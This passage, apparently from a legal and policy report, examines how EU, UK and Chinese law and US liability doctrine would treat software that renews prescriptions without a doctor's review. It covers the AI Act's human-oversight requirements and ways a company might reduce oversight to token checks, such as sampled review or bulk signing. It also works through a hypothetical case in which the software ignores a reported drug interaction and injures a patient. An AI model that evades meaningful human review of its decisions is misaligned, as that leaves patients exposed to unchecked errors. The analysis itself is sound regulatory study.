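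The guidance ranks software that directly treats or diagnoses above software that only informs. That weighs against an argument the company might make, that Rule 11 does not apply because its software makes the decision instead of informing one. If the argument succeeded and no other specific rule applied, the software would fall into class I, the lowest, and the company would have obtained a lower class by removing the doctor.

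Rule 22 puts some treatment devices in class III because they also diagnose. BSI's *MDR Classification Rules* explains that the rule applies only if the diagnostic function significantly determines how the device manages the patient, as in closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators. An insulin pump that measures glucose, calculates a dose and delivers it qualifies. The renewal service probably does not, because it takes no measurements and the patient swallows the tablets herself. Connecting a home blood-pressure monitor and letting the software adjust the dose would bring the service closer to Rule 22. The rule therefore gives companies a slight incentive to measure less, although missing measurements are the main weakness of renewal software.

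In class IIa or above, the company needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes an AI medical device as high-risk if it must be assessed by a notified body. The renewal service would therefore have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic logging, accuracy and human oversight.

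These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for medical devices on 2 August 2027, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, have an earlier deadline of 2 December 2027.

The Act applies to devices already on the market by their deadline only if their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments clarify who can use this grace period. A company could launch its renewal service in July 2028 and avoid the high-risk requirements until it made a significant change, which might happen soon if the software is built on a language model.

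Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy. Anyone who uses the system professionally must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

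None of this expressly requires a doctor to approve each renewal. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the same article normally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for medical treatment.

The company could therefore argue that sampled review, a dashboard and an off switch are enough. The best reply is that overseers must be able to reverse an output, and nobody can reverse a renewal after the patient has taken the tablets. For low-risk drugs, a regulator could reasonably accept a short delay before each order is sent, during which a doctor could stop it. A system in which nobody looks at nine in ten orders would be harder to defend.

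The 2026 amendments may weaken these requirements for medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a mechanism for limiting certain AI Act obligations where they overlap with product-specific laws, including those on medical devices. The amendments also narrow the definition of a "safety component", according to the European Parliament. That change would not help the renewal company, because its software is the whole device rather than a component.

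### The proposal to revise the device rules

A separate proposal, which the European Commission published on 16 December 2025, could change the position much more. It is meant to simplify the device regulation and reduce its burden on companies. The Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would amend the annex that contains Rules 11 and 22, among others.

The Commission's proposal would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but they apply to products in Section B only if the EU writes them into the relevant product law. Article 14 would therefore no longer apply directly to medical devices.

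One argument for the move is that device makers already have to manage risks, keep technical files and monitor products after sale, so a second, overlapping set of requirements would cost money without necessarily making patients safer. But device law has no detailed equivalent of Article 14's list of what a human overseer must be able to do. If the EU moved devices without adding one, it would remove the most important requirement for autonomous software.

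The proposal is not yet law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to it and can amend it first. Until then, the current classes and the 2028 date apply.

### Who can sign a prescription in the EU

Even a class III certificate would not entitle the software to prescribe, just as ChestLink's certification did not settle who may sign its X-ray reports. The European Union leaves the organisation and delivery of medical care to its member states, and the device regulation expressly preserves their laws on the subject.

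The EU's 2011 directive on cross-border health care defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession who is legally entitled to prescribe in the country of issue. In Germany, the prescriber must sign by hand or, for an electronic prescription, with a qualified electronic signature. Under EU law, only a natural person can create an electronic signature. A company can attach an electronic seal to show where a document came from, but the seal does not replace a doctor's signature.

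The service in Berlin would therefore need a doctor to sign the lisinopril renewal, but that does not guarantee that she reads it. German practices can use a "comfort signature", which lets a doctor sign up to 250 documents after entering her PIN once. This saves time, but it would also make it easy to approve the software's output in bulk. Her professional duties forbid signing prescriptions she has not considered, but the signature would not show whether she had considered them.

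### Data protection and automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing to renew a patient's blood-pressure tablets would almost certainly have such an effect, and approving the renewal probably would too.

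The article allows exceptions, but because the service uses health data, the company would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the company relied on consent, the patient would still have the right to obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision.

Data-protection law would therefore let her agree to an autonomous renewal, as long as she could reach a human. These rights protect her better against a wrong refusal than against a wrong approval, because a patient who receives the tablets she asked for has no obvious reason to object.

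Adding a doctor would not necessarily take the service outside Article 22. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's calculation of a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, software's recommendation to renew a prescription might itself be an automated decision if the doctor always follows the software's advice.

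### British prescribers

The company would face a similar obstacle in Leeds. Under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, nobody may supply a prescription-only medicine without a prescription from an "appropriate practitioner". These practitioners are all registered individuals. They include doctors and dentists, along with nurses, pharmacists, physiotherapists, podiatrists and some other professionals who have qualified as prescribers, sometimes with limits on what they may prescribe.

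The category of prescribers has grown. Ministers added paramedics in 2018, for example, and could in principle add software by another amendment. But existing prescribers belong to registers from which a regulator can remove them, and software has no such register.

British law also allows patient group directions, which resemble Utah's protocols. These are written instructions that let named health professionals supply a medicine to patients who fit set criteria, without an individual prescription. A pharmacist and either a doctor or a dentist must sign each one. Unlike in Utah, a registered professional must still assess the patient and supply the medicine. Software could help the professional check the criteria, but the direction could not name the software as a supplier.

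Device law is more lenient. The rules in Great Britain still follow an older EU directive, which has no equivalent of the present Rule 11. Software that neither diagnoses directly nor monitors vital functions often falls into class I, for which the manufacturer declares compliance itself. The renewal service would probably fall into class I if the regulator accepted that it did not diagnose. Northern Ireland applies the EU's device regulation, so the same product could need a notified body's certificate there but not in Great Britain.

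A 2025 reform loosened British data-protection law's general restrictions on automated decisions but kept stricter conditions for decisions that use health data. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so a doctor's token signature would not be enough to avoid those conditions.

### The AI Airlock and the national commission

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates both medicines and devices in the United Kingdom. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work through problems with AI devices. The first group included software that uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national guidelines. One of the problems was how to test for invented answers.

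The Airlock produces evidence about how to apply or improve rules but, unlike Utah's learning laboratory, does not suspend any. Taking part does not count as approval, and products remain subject to the law on prescribing. The renewal company could use the Airlock to test how often its software misses a high potassium result, but not to send unsigned orders to pharmacies.

The MHRA set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on broader reform. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that 73 percent of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views or a professional interest, so the figure is a poor measure of public opinion.

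The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), its main proposal is staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates that British learner drivers must display. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in real use. The commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's life, a public way to look up safety problems with particular devices, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

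Earlier minutes went further on autonomous systems. Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* describes a proposal for oversight of AI agents to "mirror" the assessment of health professionals. Agents would have to demonstrate their ability over time before taking on more complex work.

This resembles Utah's three phases and its idea of a "digital residency". The L-plate comparison is imperfect, because a learner who passes the test may drive alone. Renewal software that passed every stage would be authorised as a device, but a human prescriber would still have to sign its orders unless ministers also changed the medicines regulations. The MHRA's announcement does not propose this change.

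Public opinion would make such a change difficult. The commission's research partner held workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, and participants saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. Tase Oputu, the president of the Royal College of Pharmacy, welcomed the report but said it was essential that AI "supports, rather than replaces, professional judgement" on medicines. The government has not yet formally responded to the recommendations.

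### China's ban on automatic prescriptions

China has the most explicit rule. In February 2022 the National Health Commission and the country's traditional medicine administration issued trial rules for online care (国家卫生健康委, *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知*, 2022). Article 21 requires the doctor who sees the patient to issue the prescription personally and strictly prohibits using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Article 13 bars AI software from impersonating a doctor or providing care in a doctor's place.

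Chinese doctors may renew prescriptions online, because the rules allow online care only for follow-up visits. In Guangzhou the woman would have to supply records with a clear diagnosis, such as notes from an earlier appointment. The doctor would keep copies and decide whether the case qualified as a follow-up. If the woman's condition had changed, the doctor would have to end the online visit and send her to a physical clinic.

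Utah only encourages Doctronic's patients to share their records. The Chinese requirement is stricter, but it would not necessarily reveal a high potassium level, because a record can show that a patient has high blood pressure without including a recent blood test.

The Chinese rules also give regulators much more data. Hospitals must keep online medical records for at least 15 years and open a data connection to a provincial monitoring platform, which collects prescriptions, complaints and adverse events. Although doctors may not use AI to issue prescriptions, the rules encourage provinces to use it to judge whether online care was reasonable, which may include checking prescriptions.

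The ban applies to medical institutions that provide care online. It does not directly cover software used by doctors in ordinary clinics, but the law reserves prescribing for licensed doctors there too. The rules have been labelled "trial" for more than four years, and Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), a guide by Chinese lawyers, still listed them as part of the legal framework in June 2026.

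### How much AI may do before a Chinese doctor signs

China is also actively promoting medical AI. A policy from five national agencies aims to give nearly all primary care providers AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment by 2030 (国家卫生健康委, 2025). An official guide to possible uses, 国家卫生健康委's *卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*, covers most of the steps in a prescription renewal.

A chatbot could take the history of the woman on lisinopril before her appointment and draft the notes. Another program could suggest a drug to her doctor and warn of interactions. After the doctor had prescribed, software could help the pharmacist review the order, remind the patient to take her tablets and ask about side effects. The guide consistently describes these tools as assisting doctors and pharmacists.

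The rules are less clear on whether software may fill in the whole prescription for the doctor to sign. The ban on generating prescriptions "automatically" may cover only those that no doctor has considered, or it may also cover drafts. Because the doctor must issue the prescription personally, a company would be safer if its software suggested lisinopril and the doctor wrote the order.

Device rules depend on the data the software uses. Chambers explains that China's drug regulator registers medical software in three classes, and that AI for diagnosing high-risk conditions is generally in class III, the highest. Under the regulator's 2021 guideline on AI software, products that give medication advice using relatively unproven algorithms are also in class III if they analyse data from medical devices. A patient's own account of her symptoms does not count as such data. A prescription-renewal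 chatbot that relied only on her answers might therefore not be a device, whereas one that analysed readings from her blood-pressure monitor could be in class III.

### Enforcement and the pharmacist's check

Officials have repeated the ban several times, which suggests that companies have not always obeyed it. Hunan Provincial Government's *Hunan Bars Use of AI to Prescribe Medicines* (2025) describes one such notice, from the province's health insurance authority. *向“虚假问诊”“AI代开方”亮剑 江西开出治理处方药零售乱象第一方* (舒, 2026) reports that three agencies in Jiangxi agreed in June 2026 to share data and jointly punish the use of AI to write prescriptions. Hainan followed in July with rules that also require a pharmacist to check each doctor's prescription (李, 2026, *海南全面规范处方药零售管理*). Hainan has kept the ban even though it hosts a national pilot for digital treatments.

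The abuse behind these notices differs from anything alleged in Utah. On some Chinese shopping platforms, customers chose a drug first and then received a prescription, sometimes within seconds, that served only to complete the sale.

In May 2026 the national drug regulator extended the restriction to reviewing prescriptions. Its guide for online pharmacies allows only licensed pharmacists to review prescriptions, forbids AI to do it for them, and requires each pharmacist's daily number of reviews to stay within a reasonable range. Interviewed for 法治日报's *处方药网售新规要求实名购药严禁人工智能替代审方* (2026), the law professor Wu Yiwen justified the rule on the grounds that AI might produce a plausible review containing a fatal error. The lawyer Jiang Yang added that a pharmacy would still break the rule if AI screened the prescriptions and a pharmacist checked them only as a formality.

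Even when a signature is required, a reviewer may have too many cases to examine any of them properly. The daily limit addresses this problem, but "reasonable" is vague, and a low daily count would not prove that the reviews were genuine.

A complete ban also rules out software that might handle simple renewals more safely than a hurried doctor. This drawback may matter less in China than in Utah. Chambers reports that China had more than 3,300 internet hospitals by the end of 2024, so many patients there can already get a renewal from a doctor without travelling.

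### The three regimes compared

The table classifies the service as described at the start, with no doctor approving renewals in advance.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely device class | IIb for lisinopril, possibly III for riskier drugs | I in Great Britain, as in the EU in Northern Ireland | Possibly not a device if it uses only the patient's answers, III if it analyses device data |
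| Human signature | A health professional whom national law allows to prescribe | A doctor or another "appropriate practitioner" | The doctor who sees the patient, followed by a pharmacist's review |
| Who may waive the signature rule | National lawmakers | Ministers, by amending the medicines regulations, normally with Parliament's approval | Nobody under the 2022 rules, though the national authorities could revise them |

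The device classes differ widely, but the service would be illegal in all three places because the required signature is missing. Changing the device class would not affect that problem.

The last row explains most of the contrast with Utah, where two officials can waive a licensing rule for one company by signing a contract. An EU country's device authority can exempt a product from certification in the interest of public health, but that power does not extend to the law on prescribing. In China, provinces must write their own measures to carry out the 2022 rules, which the National Health Commission interprets, but neither power allows them to exempt a company.

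The company could still sell a version in which a doctor decides on every renewal. In Berlin and Leeds, the software could prepare the order for the doctor to sign. In Guangzhou, it would be safer for the software to leave the prescription blank until the doctor has seen the patient's records.

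## Who is liable when an automated renewal causes harm

Two officials could waive Utah's licensing rules for Doctronic, but patients kept their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement*, the contract Doctronic signed in October 2025, preserves every legal remedy of a person harmed by the company's AI, but it does not specify which of several possible defendants should pay.

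Suppose a 67-year-old man in Utah has an irregular heartbeat and takes apixaban to prevent a stroke. The drug prevents clots, which also makes bleeding more likely. He recently started taking naproxen, an over-the-counter painkiller, for a sore knee. Naproxen is an NSAID, a type of drug that can damage the stomach lining and add to the risk of bleeding. He tells the chatbot about the naproxen, but it renews his apixaban for 90 days anyway. Three weeks later he is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer. By then the pilot has reached its last phase, in which physicians read only 5 to 10 percent of renewals, and nobody has read his.

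A patient could easily get both drugs through this service, because Doctronic's formulary includes apixaban, naproxen and eight other NSAIDs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May 2026 memo has screening questions for apixaban that cover NSAIDs, so the man's lawyer could cite the memo to show that the danger was well known.

### What the patient has to prove

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. To prove it, the man must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful professional, and so caused him harm. An expert could readily testify that a careful clinician would have acted on the naproxen.

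Causation is harder to prove. A good doctor would probably not have stopped the apixaban, since that could have led to a stroke, but would have told the patient to stop the naproxen. He therefore has to show that this advice would, more likely than not, have prevented the bleed.

If naproxen multiplies the rate of bleeding by *R*, it accounts for (*R* − 1)/*R* of the bleeds among people taking both drugs. This share must be more than half, so doubling the rate, which gives exactly half, is not quite enough. Tripling it gives two-thirds. Evidence about the man, such as an ulcer typical of NSAIDs, could matter more than these averages. The defendants could also argue that he would have ignored the advice.

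### The physician named on the order

The physician whose name is on the renewal is an obvious defendant. Under Doctronic's current *Terms of Service*, each Utah renewal creates a physician–patient relationship with her and counts as her practice of medicine, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal".

That gives the man the duty of care he needs, but it is less clear that she breached it. He could argue that no careful physician would let software renew a blood thinner in her name without reviewing the renewal, or that her protocol should have blocked it. She could reply that she reasonably relied on a system that state officials had vetted. If a court agreed, it would find that she had not breached her duty.

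The state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline the physician for acting only as the named prescriber. That agreement does not bind a jury, so she could still lose a malpractice case. A physician who is the named prescriber on thousands of renewals also takes on a risk that she cannot reduce by being careful with each patient.

Her position would be simpler in the pilot's first phase. If she approved the order with the man's answers in front of her, the mistake would be hers too. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the professional responsible when a human confirms an AI's suggestion. Automation bias would not necessarily excuse her, even if it contributed to the error.

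The man would probably also sue the medical practice she works for, which is legally separate from the software company. Employers usually have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, a rule called vicarious liability.

### The company that built the software

The man's simplest claim against Doctronic is ordinary negligence. Doctronic's contract with Utah requires the software to review all of a patient's medicines and supplements for harmful interactions. He told the software about the naproxen, and it failed to act.

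Doctronic could argue that, under its terms, the physician and not the company is practising medicine when a prescription is renewed. The state's May memo weakens that defence, because the office concluded in it that Doctronic was in effect "exercising the clinical judgment that gives rise to malpractice exposure". A court would not have to agree, but the man could cite the opinion of the agency that let the company operate.

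He could also claim under product liability. A product can be defective because of how the company made it, how the company designed it, or what warnings came with it. For a design claim, his lawyer would look for a safer alternative that was practical at the time. An obvious one here is a fixed rule that stops every apixaban renewal for a patient who reports taking an NSAID.

Whether the software is a "product" is less certain. American courts developed product liability for physical goods and have often treated software as a service or as information. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a move toward treating software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal district court held in May 2025 that an AI chatbot could be a product for a design-defect claim, despite disclaimers in the company's terms. The parties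 settled in January 2026, before any appeal. The ruling helps the man, but it does not bind a court in Utah.

### The learned-intermediary rule

Under the learned-intermediary rule, drug makers usually have to warn doctors, rather than each patient, about a drug's risks. Courts reason that the prescriber knows the patient and can pass on what matters. The rule would probably protect the maker of apixaban, whose label warns prescribers about NSAIDs.

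While physicians approve every renewal, Doctronic could try to use the same defence by showing that it had warned them about the software's limits. That defence would be much weaker once physicians stopped approving each one. Etkin and Joralemon argue that when AI advises a patient directly, no clinician stands between the developer and the patient, so the reason for protecting the developer disappears. They leave Utah's renewals out of their analysis because renewals raise separate questions about licensing and about companies practising medicine. But their reasoning fits the man's case well, because the physician named on his order had never heard of him and so could not have passed on a warning.

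The rule also covers only failures to warn. Even if it applied, he could still claim that the software was badly designed.

### When federal law blocks a claim

Under a doctrine called pre-emption, federal law sometimes overrides state injury claims. For medical devices, a federal statute stops states from imposing safety requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the statute bars injury claims over a device with premarket approval, unless the state's requirements parallel the FDA's. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that entered the market through a 510(k), because that review had only compared the device with an older one.

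Doctronic has not announced any FDA authorisation. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the FDA declined to comment on the pilot because it considered the issue outside its purview. The company would therefore struggle to name a federal requirement that conflicts with the man's claim.

A patient hurt by a device with premarket approval could find it harder to sue than a patient hurt by renewal software the FDA has never examined. Premarket approval is expensive, but it would give a developer some protection in court.

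### Doctronic's terms, before and after May 2026

Doctronic's terms once tried to rule out nearly all of these claims. The terms dated March 2024, before the Utah pilot, warned users that Doctronic was "frequently incorrect" and said that using the service created no relationship between a patient and a licensed professional (Doctronic, 2024). Stanford Law School's summary of Mello's March 2026 article raised questions about accountability because the terms still disclaimed liability.

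In the terms that the state's AI office reviewed in May, the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A renewal costs $4, so a patient who renewed one drug every month would have paid $24 in six months. Damages would therefore have been limited to $200 for an injury that could easily cost tens of thousands of dollars to treat.

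The office proposed three changes, and the company has made most of them.

| Earlier terms | The state's proposal for renewals | Current terms for Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|
| No liability for malpractice | Delete the clause and do not replace it | The clause is gone |
| No doctor–patient relationship | Delete the denial | A relationship exists with the named physician |
| Damages limited to $200 or six months' fees | Remove the limit | Damages limited to what the relevant insurance covers |

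The new limit is far better for the man, but the terms do not give the amount. It could also be too low to cover every claim if one fault injures many people at once, which a doctor's mistake seldom does but a software update could. Suppose the policy pays at most $3 million a year and the same error causes 20 serious bleeds, each leading to a $400,000 claim. The claims would total $8 million, and an equal split of the $3 million would give each patient $150,000.

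The terms also still exclude "consequential" and punitive damages where the law allows, and they require individual arbitration. The man would first have to spend 30 days trying to settle informally. He would then take his claim to a private arbitrator, without a jury and without joining other injured patients. He could have avoided arbitration by mailing a letter to San Francisco within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms. Since his ulcer bled after three weeks, he might have had about nine days left to send it, probably while in the hospital.

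The Utah Office of AI Policy now requires companies to insure against malpractice by AI, or to set aside their own money, before they enrol a patient. It also forbids them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their terms. The 2025 contract lists adequate financial resources among Doctronic's obligations, but not insurance. Nonalgorithmic reports that the company carries malpractice cover, and slides from the State of Utah list clearer liability terms among the improvements to the pilot.

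### The original doctor and the pharmacy

The man would have the weakest claim against the cardiologist who first prescribed apixaban, because she did not issue this renewal and may not know that it happened. He would have a case if she had never warned him to avoid NSAIDs, but that claim would be about her own advice rather than the renewal.

Doctors are already expected to ask about everything a patient takes, including over-the-counter drugs. Etkin and Joralemon suggest that failing to ask whether a patient has had prescribing advice from a chatbot may also come to be seen as substandard care. They cite an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians in which 29 percent had never had a patient disclose using AI. If the cardiologist had seen the man a week after the renewal, she might have learned about both the chatbot and the naproxen by asking one question. Holding her liable for not asking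 would still be harsh, since Doctronic could simply have notified her.

The claim against the pharmacy depends on where the man got his painkiller. If the pharmacy dispensed prescription naproxen to him, its records should have produced a warning, and a pharmacist who ignored it could be negligent. If he bought the tablets at a supermarket, the pharmacy had no record of them.

Utah's Supreme Court has extended the learned-intermediary rule to pharmacies, so they are not strictly liable for failing to warn about the general risks of a drug they dispense correctly. But in *Downing v. Hyland Pharmacy* (2008), it let a patient sue for negligence over a drug that had been withdrawn from the market. No doctor had read the order in the man's case, so the pharmacy might also face questions about whether the rule still protects it or whether it should bear more of the blame. Doctronic's renewals are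 labelled as coming from AI, and a jury might think the label should have made the pharmacist more careful.

### The state

The man could sue Utah for letting the software operate, but he would probably lose. State law generally protects the government from claims over its decisions to issue licences, approvals and similar permissions.

Doctronic has agreed to hold the AI office and the licensing division harmless, so the company would bear the cost of any claim against them. The contract also lets other parts of the state sue Doctronic. Utah therefore gets the evidence from the pilot while the company carries the financial risk, which is a reasonable bargain for taxpayers if the company can pay.

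### Five parties and one injury

According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, JAMA Internal Medicine, August 31, 2026), a patient whose physician renews the wrong drug can turn to a named, licensed clinician, a board and an insurer. With automated renewal, responsibility is spread across the developer, a physician who reviewed an earlier batch of requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms.

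They also criticised the terms for denying a physician–patient relationship, capping damages and requiring arbitration. The current terms no longer deny that relationship for Utah renewals, and they relax the cap on damages. The broader criticism still holds, because naming a physician gives the patient someone to sue but doesn't show who made the mistake.

The number of parties affects how much the patient receives. In Utah, each defendant normally pays only its own share of the fault. Suppose the patient's losses are $500,000, and a jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to Doctronic, 30 percent to the physician and 20 percent to the pharmacy. Doctronic owes $250,000. If the physician's insurer refuses to pay and she cannot, Doctronic and the pharmacy do not have to make up her $150,000.

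A jury could also assign part of the fault to the patient and reduce his award if he had forgotten to mention that he was taking naproxen. He would reply that the software should have asked about common painkillers by name, since many people do not think of over-the-counter tablets as medicine.

### The missing medical record

To prove any of this, the man needs to know what the chatbot asked and what he answered. Utah relieved Doctronic of the usual telehealth duty to create and keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Jaiswal and colleagues also objected to this exemption.

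The evidence probably exists, because Doctronic promised in its proposal to the state to log every decision point, and an arbitrator or court could order the company to hand over the logs. But a patient usually needs his records before he files a claim, so that a lawyer can decide whether the case is worth taking. If an ordinary clinic had treated him, he could simply request them.

The state may have granted this relief because the renewal is brief and the patient's own doctor keeps the main record. That would make sense if Doctronic sent the doctor a record of the renewal. Otherwise, the company may hold the only account of the decision that harmed the patient. Giving every patient a transcript would cost the company almost nothing.

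### Developers that accept liability

Some developers avoid much of this uncertainty by accepting liability themselves. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening system formerly called IDx-DR, accepts liability for the system's results in its contracts with clinics. A doctor who refers patients based on those results does not have to rely on her own insurance if the software's diagnosis is wrong.

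The AMA has favoured this approach since 2019. Its policy is that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures, and must accept it through suitable insurance and their agreements with users. The policy suits the AMA's members, who would otherwise face the claims, but it also makes economic sense, because only the developer can fix the software and so should have the strongest financial reason to do so.

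*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* similarly assigns liability to the developer when an autonomous tool is used correctly, and to the clinician when a tool only assists. Doctronic's arrangement does not fit neatly into either category. The company accepts some liability in its terms, but those terms attribute an autonomous decision to a physician who may not have made it.

Eye screening is easier to insure than prescribing. Digital Diagnostics sells one test with known error rates, whereas Doctronic's software handles about 190 drugs and has a short record. If the average successful claim cost $400,000, one such claim in every 100,000 renewals would use up the entire $4 renewal fee. An insurer would need far more evidence than Utah's pilot has produced to price this risk accurately.

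### What American courts have not decided

No court has ruled on liability for a prescription that software renewed by itself. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase in early November and had not yet produced such a case.

A judge would have to decide whether renewal software is a product under Utah law, and whether a physician is negligent if she trusts a protocol and never reads the order. It is also unsettled whether the software has to match a careful physician or only other careful software. The first standard would help the man more, because any competent doctor knows the danger of combining apixaban and naproxen. A court might also refuse to enforce the insurance limit, since judges in many states distrust agreements in which patients give up malpractice claims in advance.

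Arbitration could leave the question of who is liable unsettled for years. An arbitrator's decision is normally private and does not bind anyone else, so patients injured later could learn nothing from earlier cases. Utah could prevent this by requiring companies in its pilots to let injured patients go to court, or at least to publish the outcomes of their arbitrations.

### The same case in the European Union

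Now suppose the man lives in Berlin, where the company launches its service in January 2027. A German doctor signs the renewals in bulk without reading them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, implemented through national laws, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud, so it settles the first American question. The man must show that the software was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but he does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

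Once he had presented a plausible claim, a court could also order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court would presume the software defective if the company refused, or if the software breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.

Causation also becomes easier to prove. If the software is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. A missed interaction between apixaban and naproxen would be expected to cause bleeding. The company could still rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that something else caused the ulcer.

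Several of the obstacles in Utah would disappear:

- The company could not use its terms to exclude or cap its liability under the directive.
- If several companies were liable for the same damage, he could recover all of it from any one of them. That could include the supplier of a defective language model built into the service.
- A mistake by the doctor or pharmacist would not reduce what the developer owed him, although his own fault could.
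- The developer would remain responsible for defects that it introduced through later updates.

The company's best argument would be that it provides a medical service, because the directive covers products and not services as such. Terms like Doctronic's, which call each renewal a physician's practice of medicine, would support this argument. But a court would have good reason to reject it, because the software made the mistake and the doctor contributed only a signature. The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that some countries restrict. That defence would be hopeless if the software missed an interaction printed in the drug's own leaflet.

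The directive does not cover the doctor's negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after finding no prospect of agreement. The man's claim against the doctor would therefore depend on German law, which already gives patients some help with proof. If a doctor fails to record a medically necessary step, German courts presume that she did not take it. The doctor who signed his renewal unread would have no note of asking about painkillers, so a Berlin court would presume that she had not asked.
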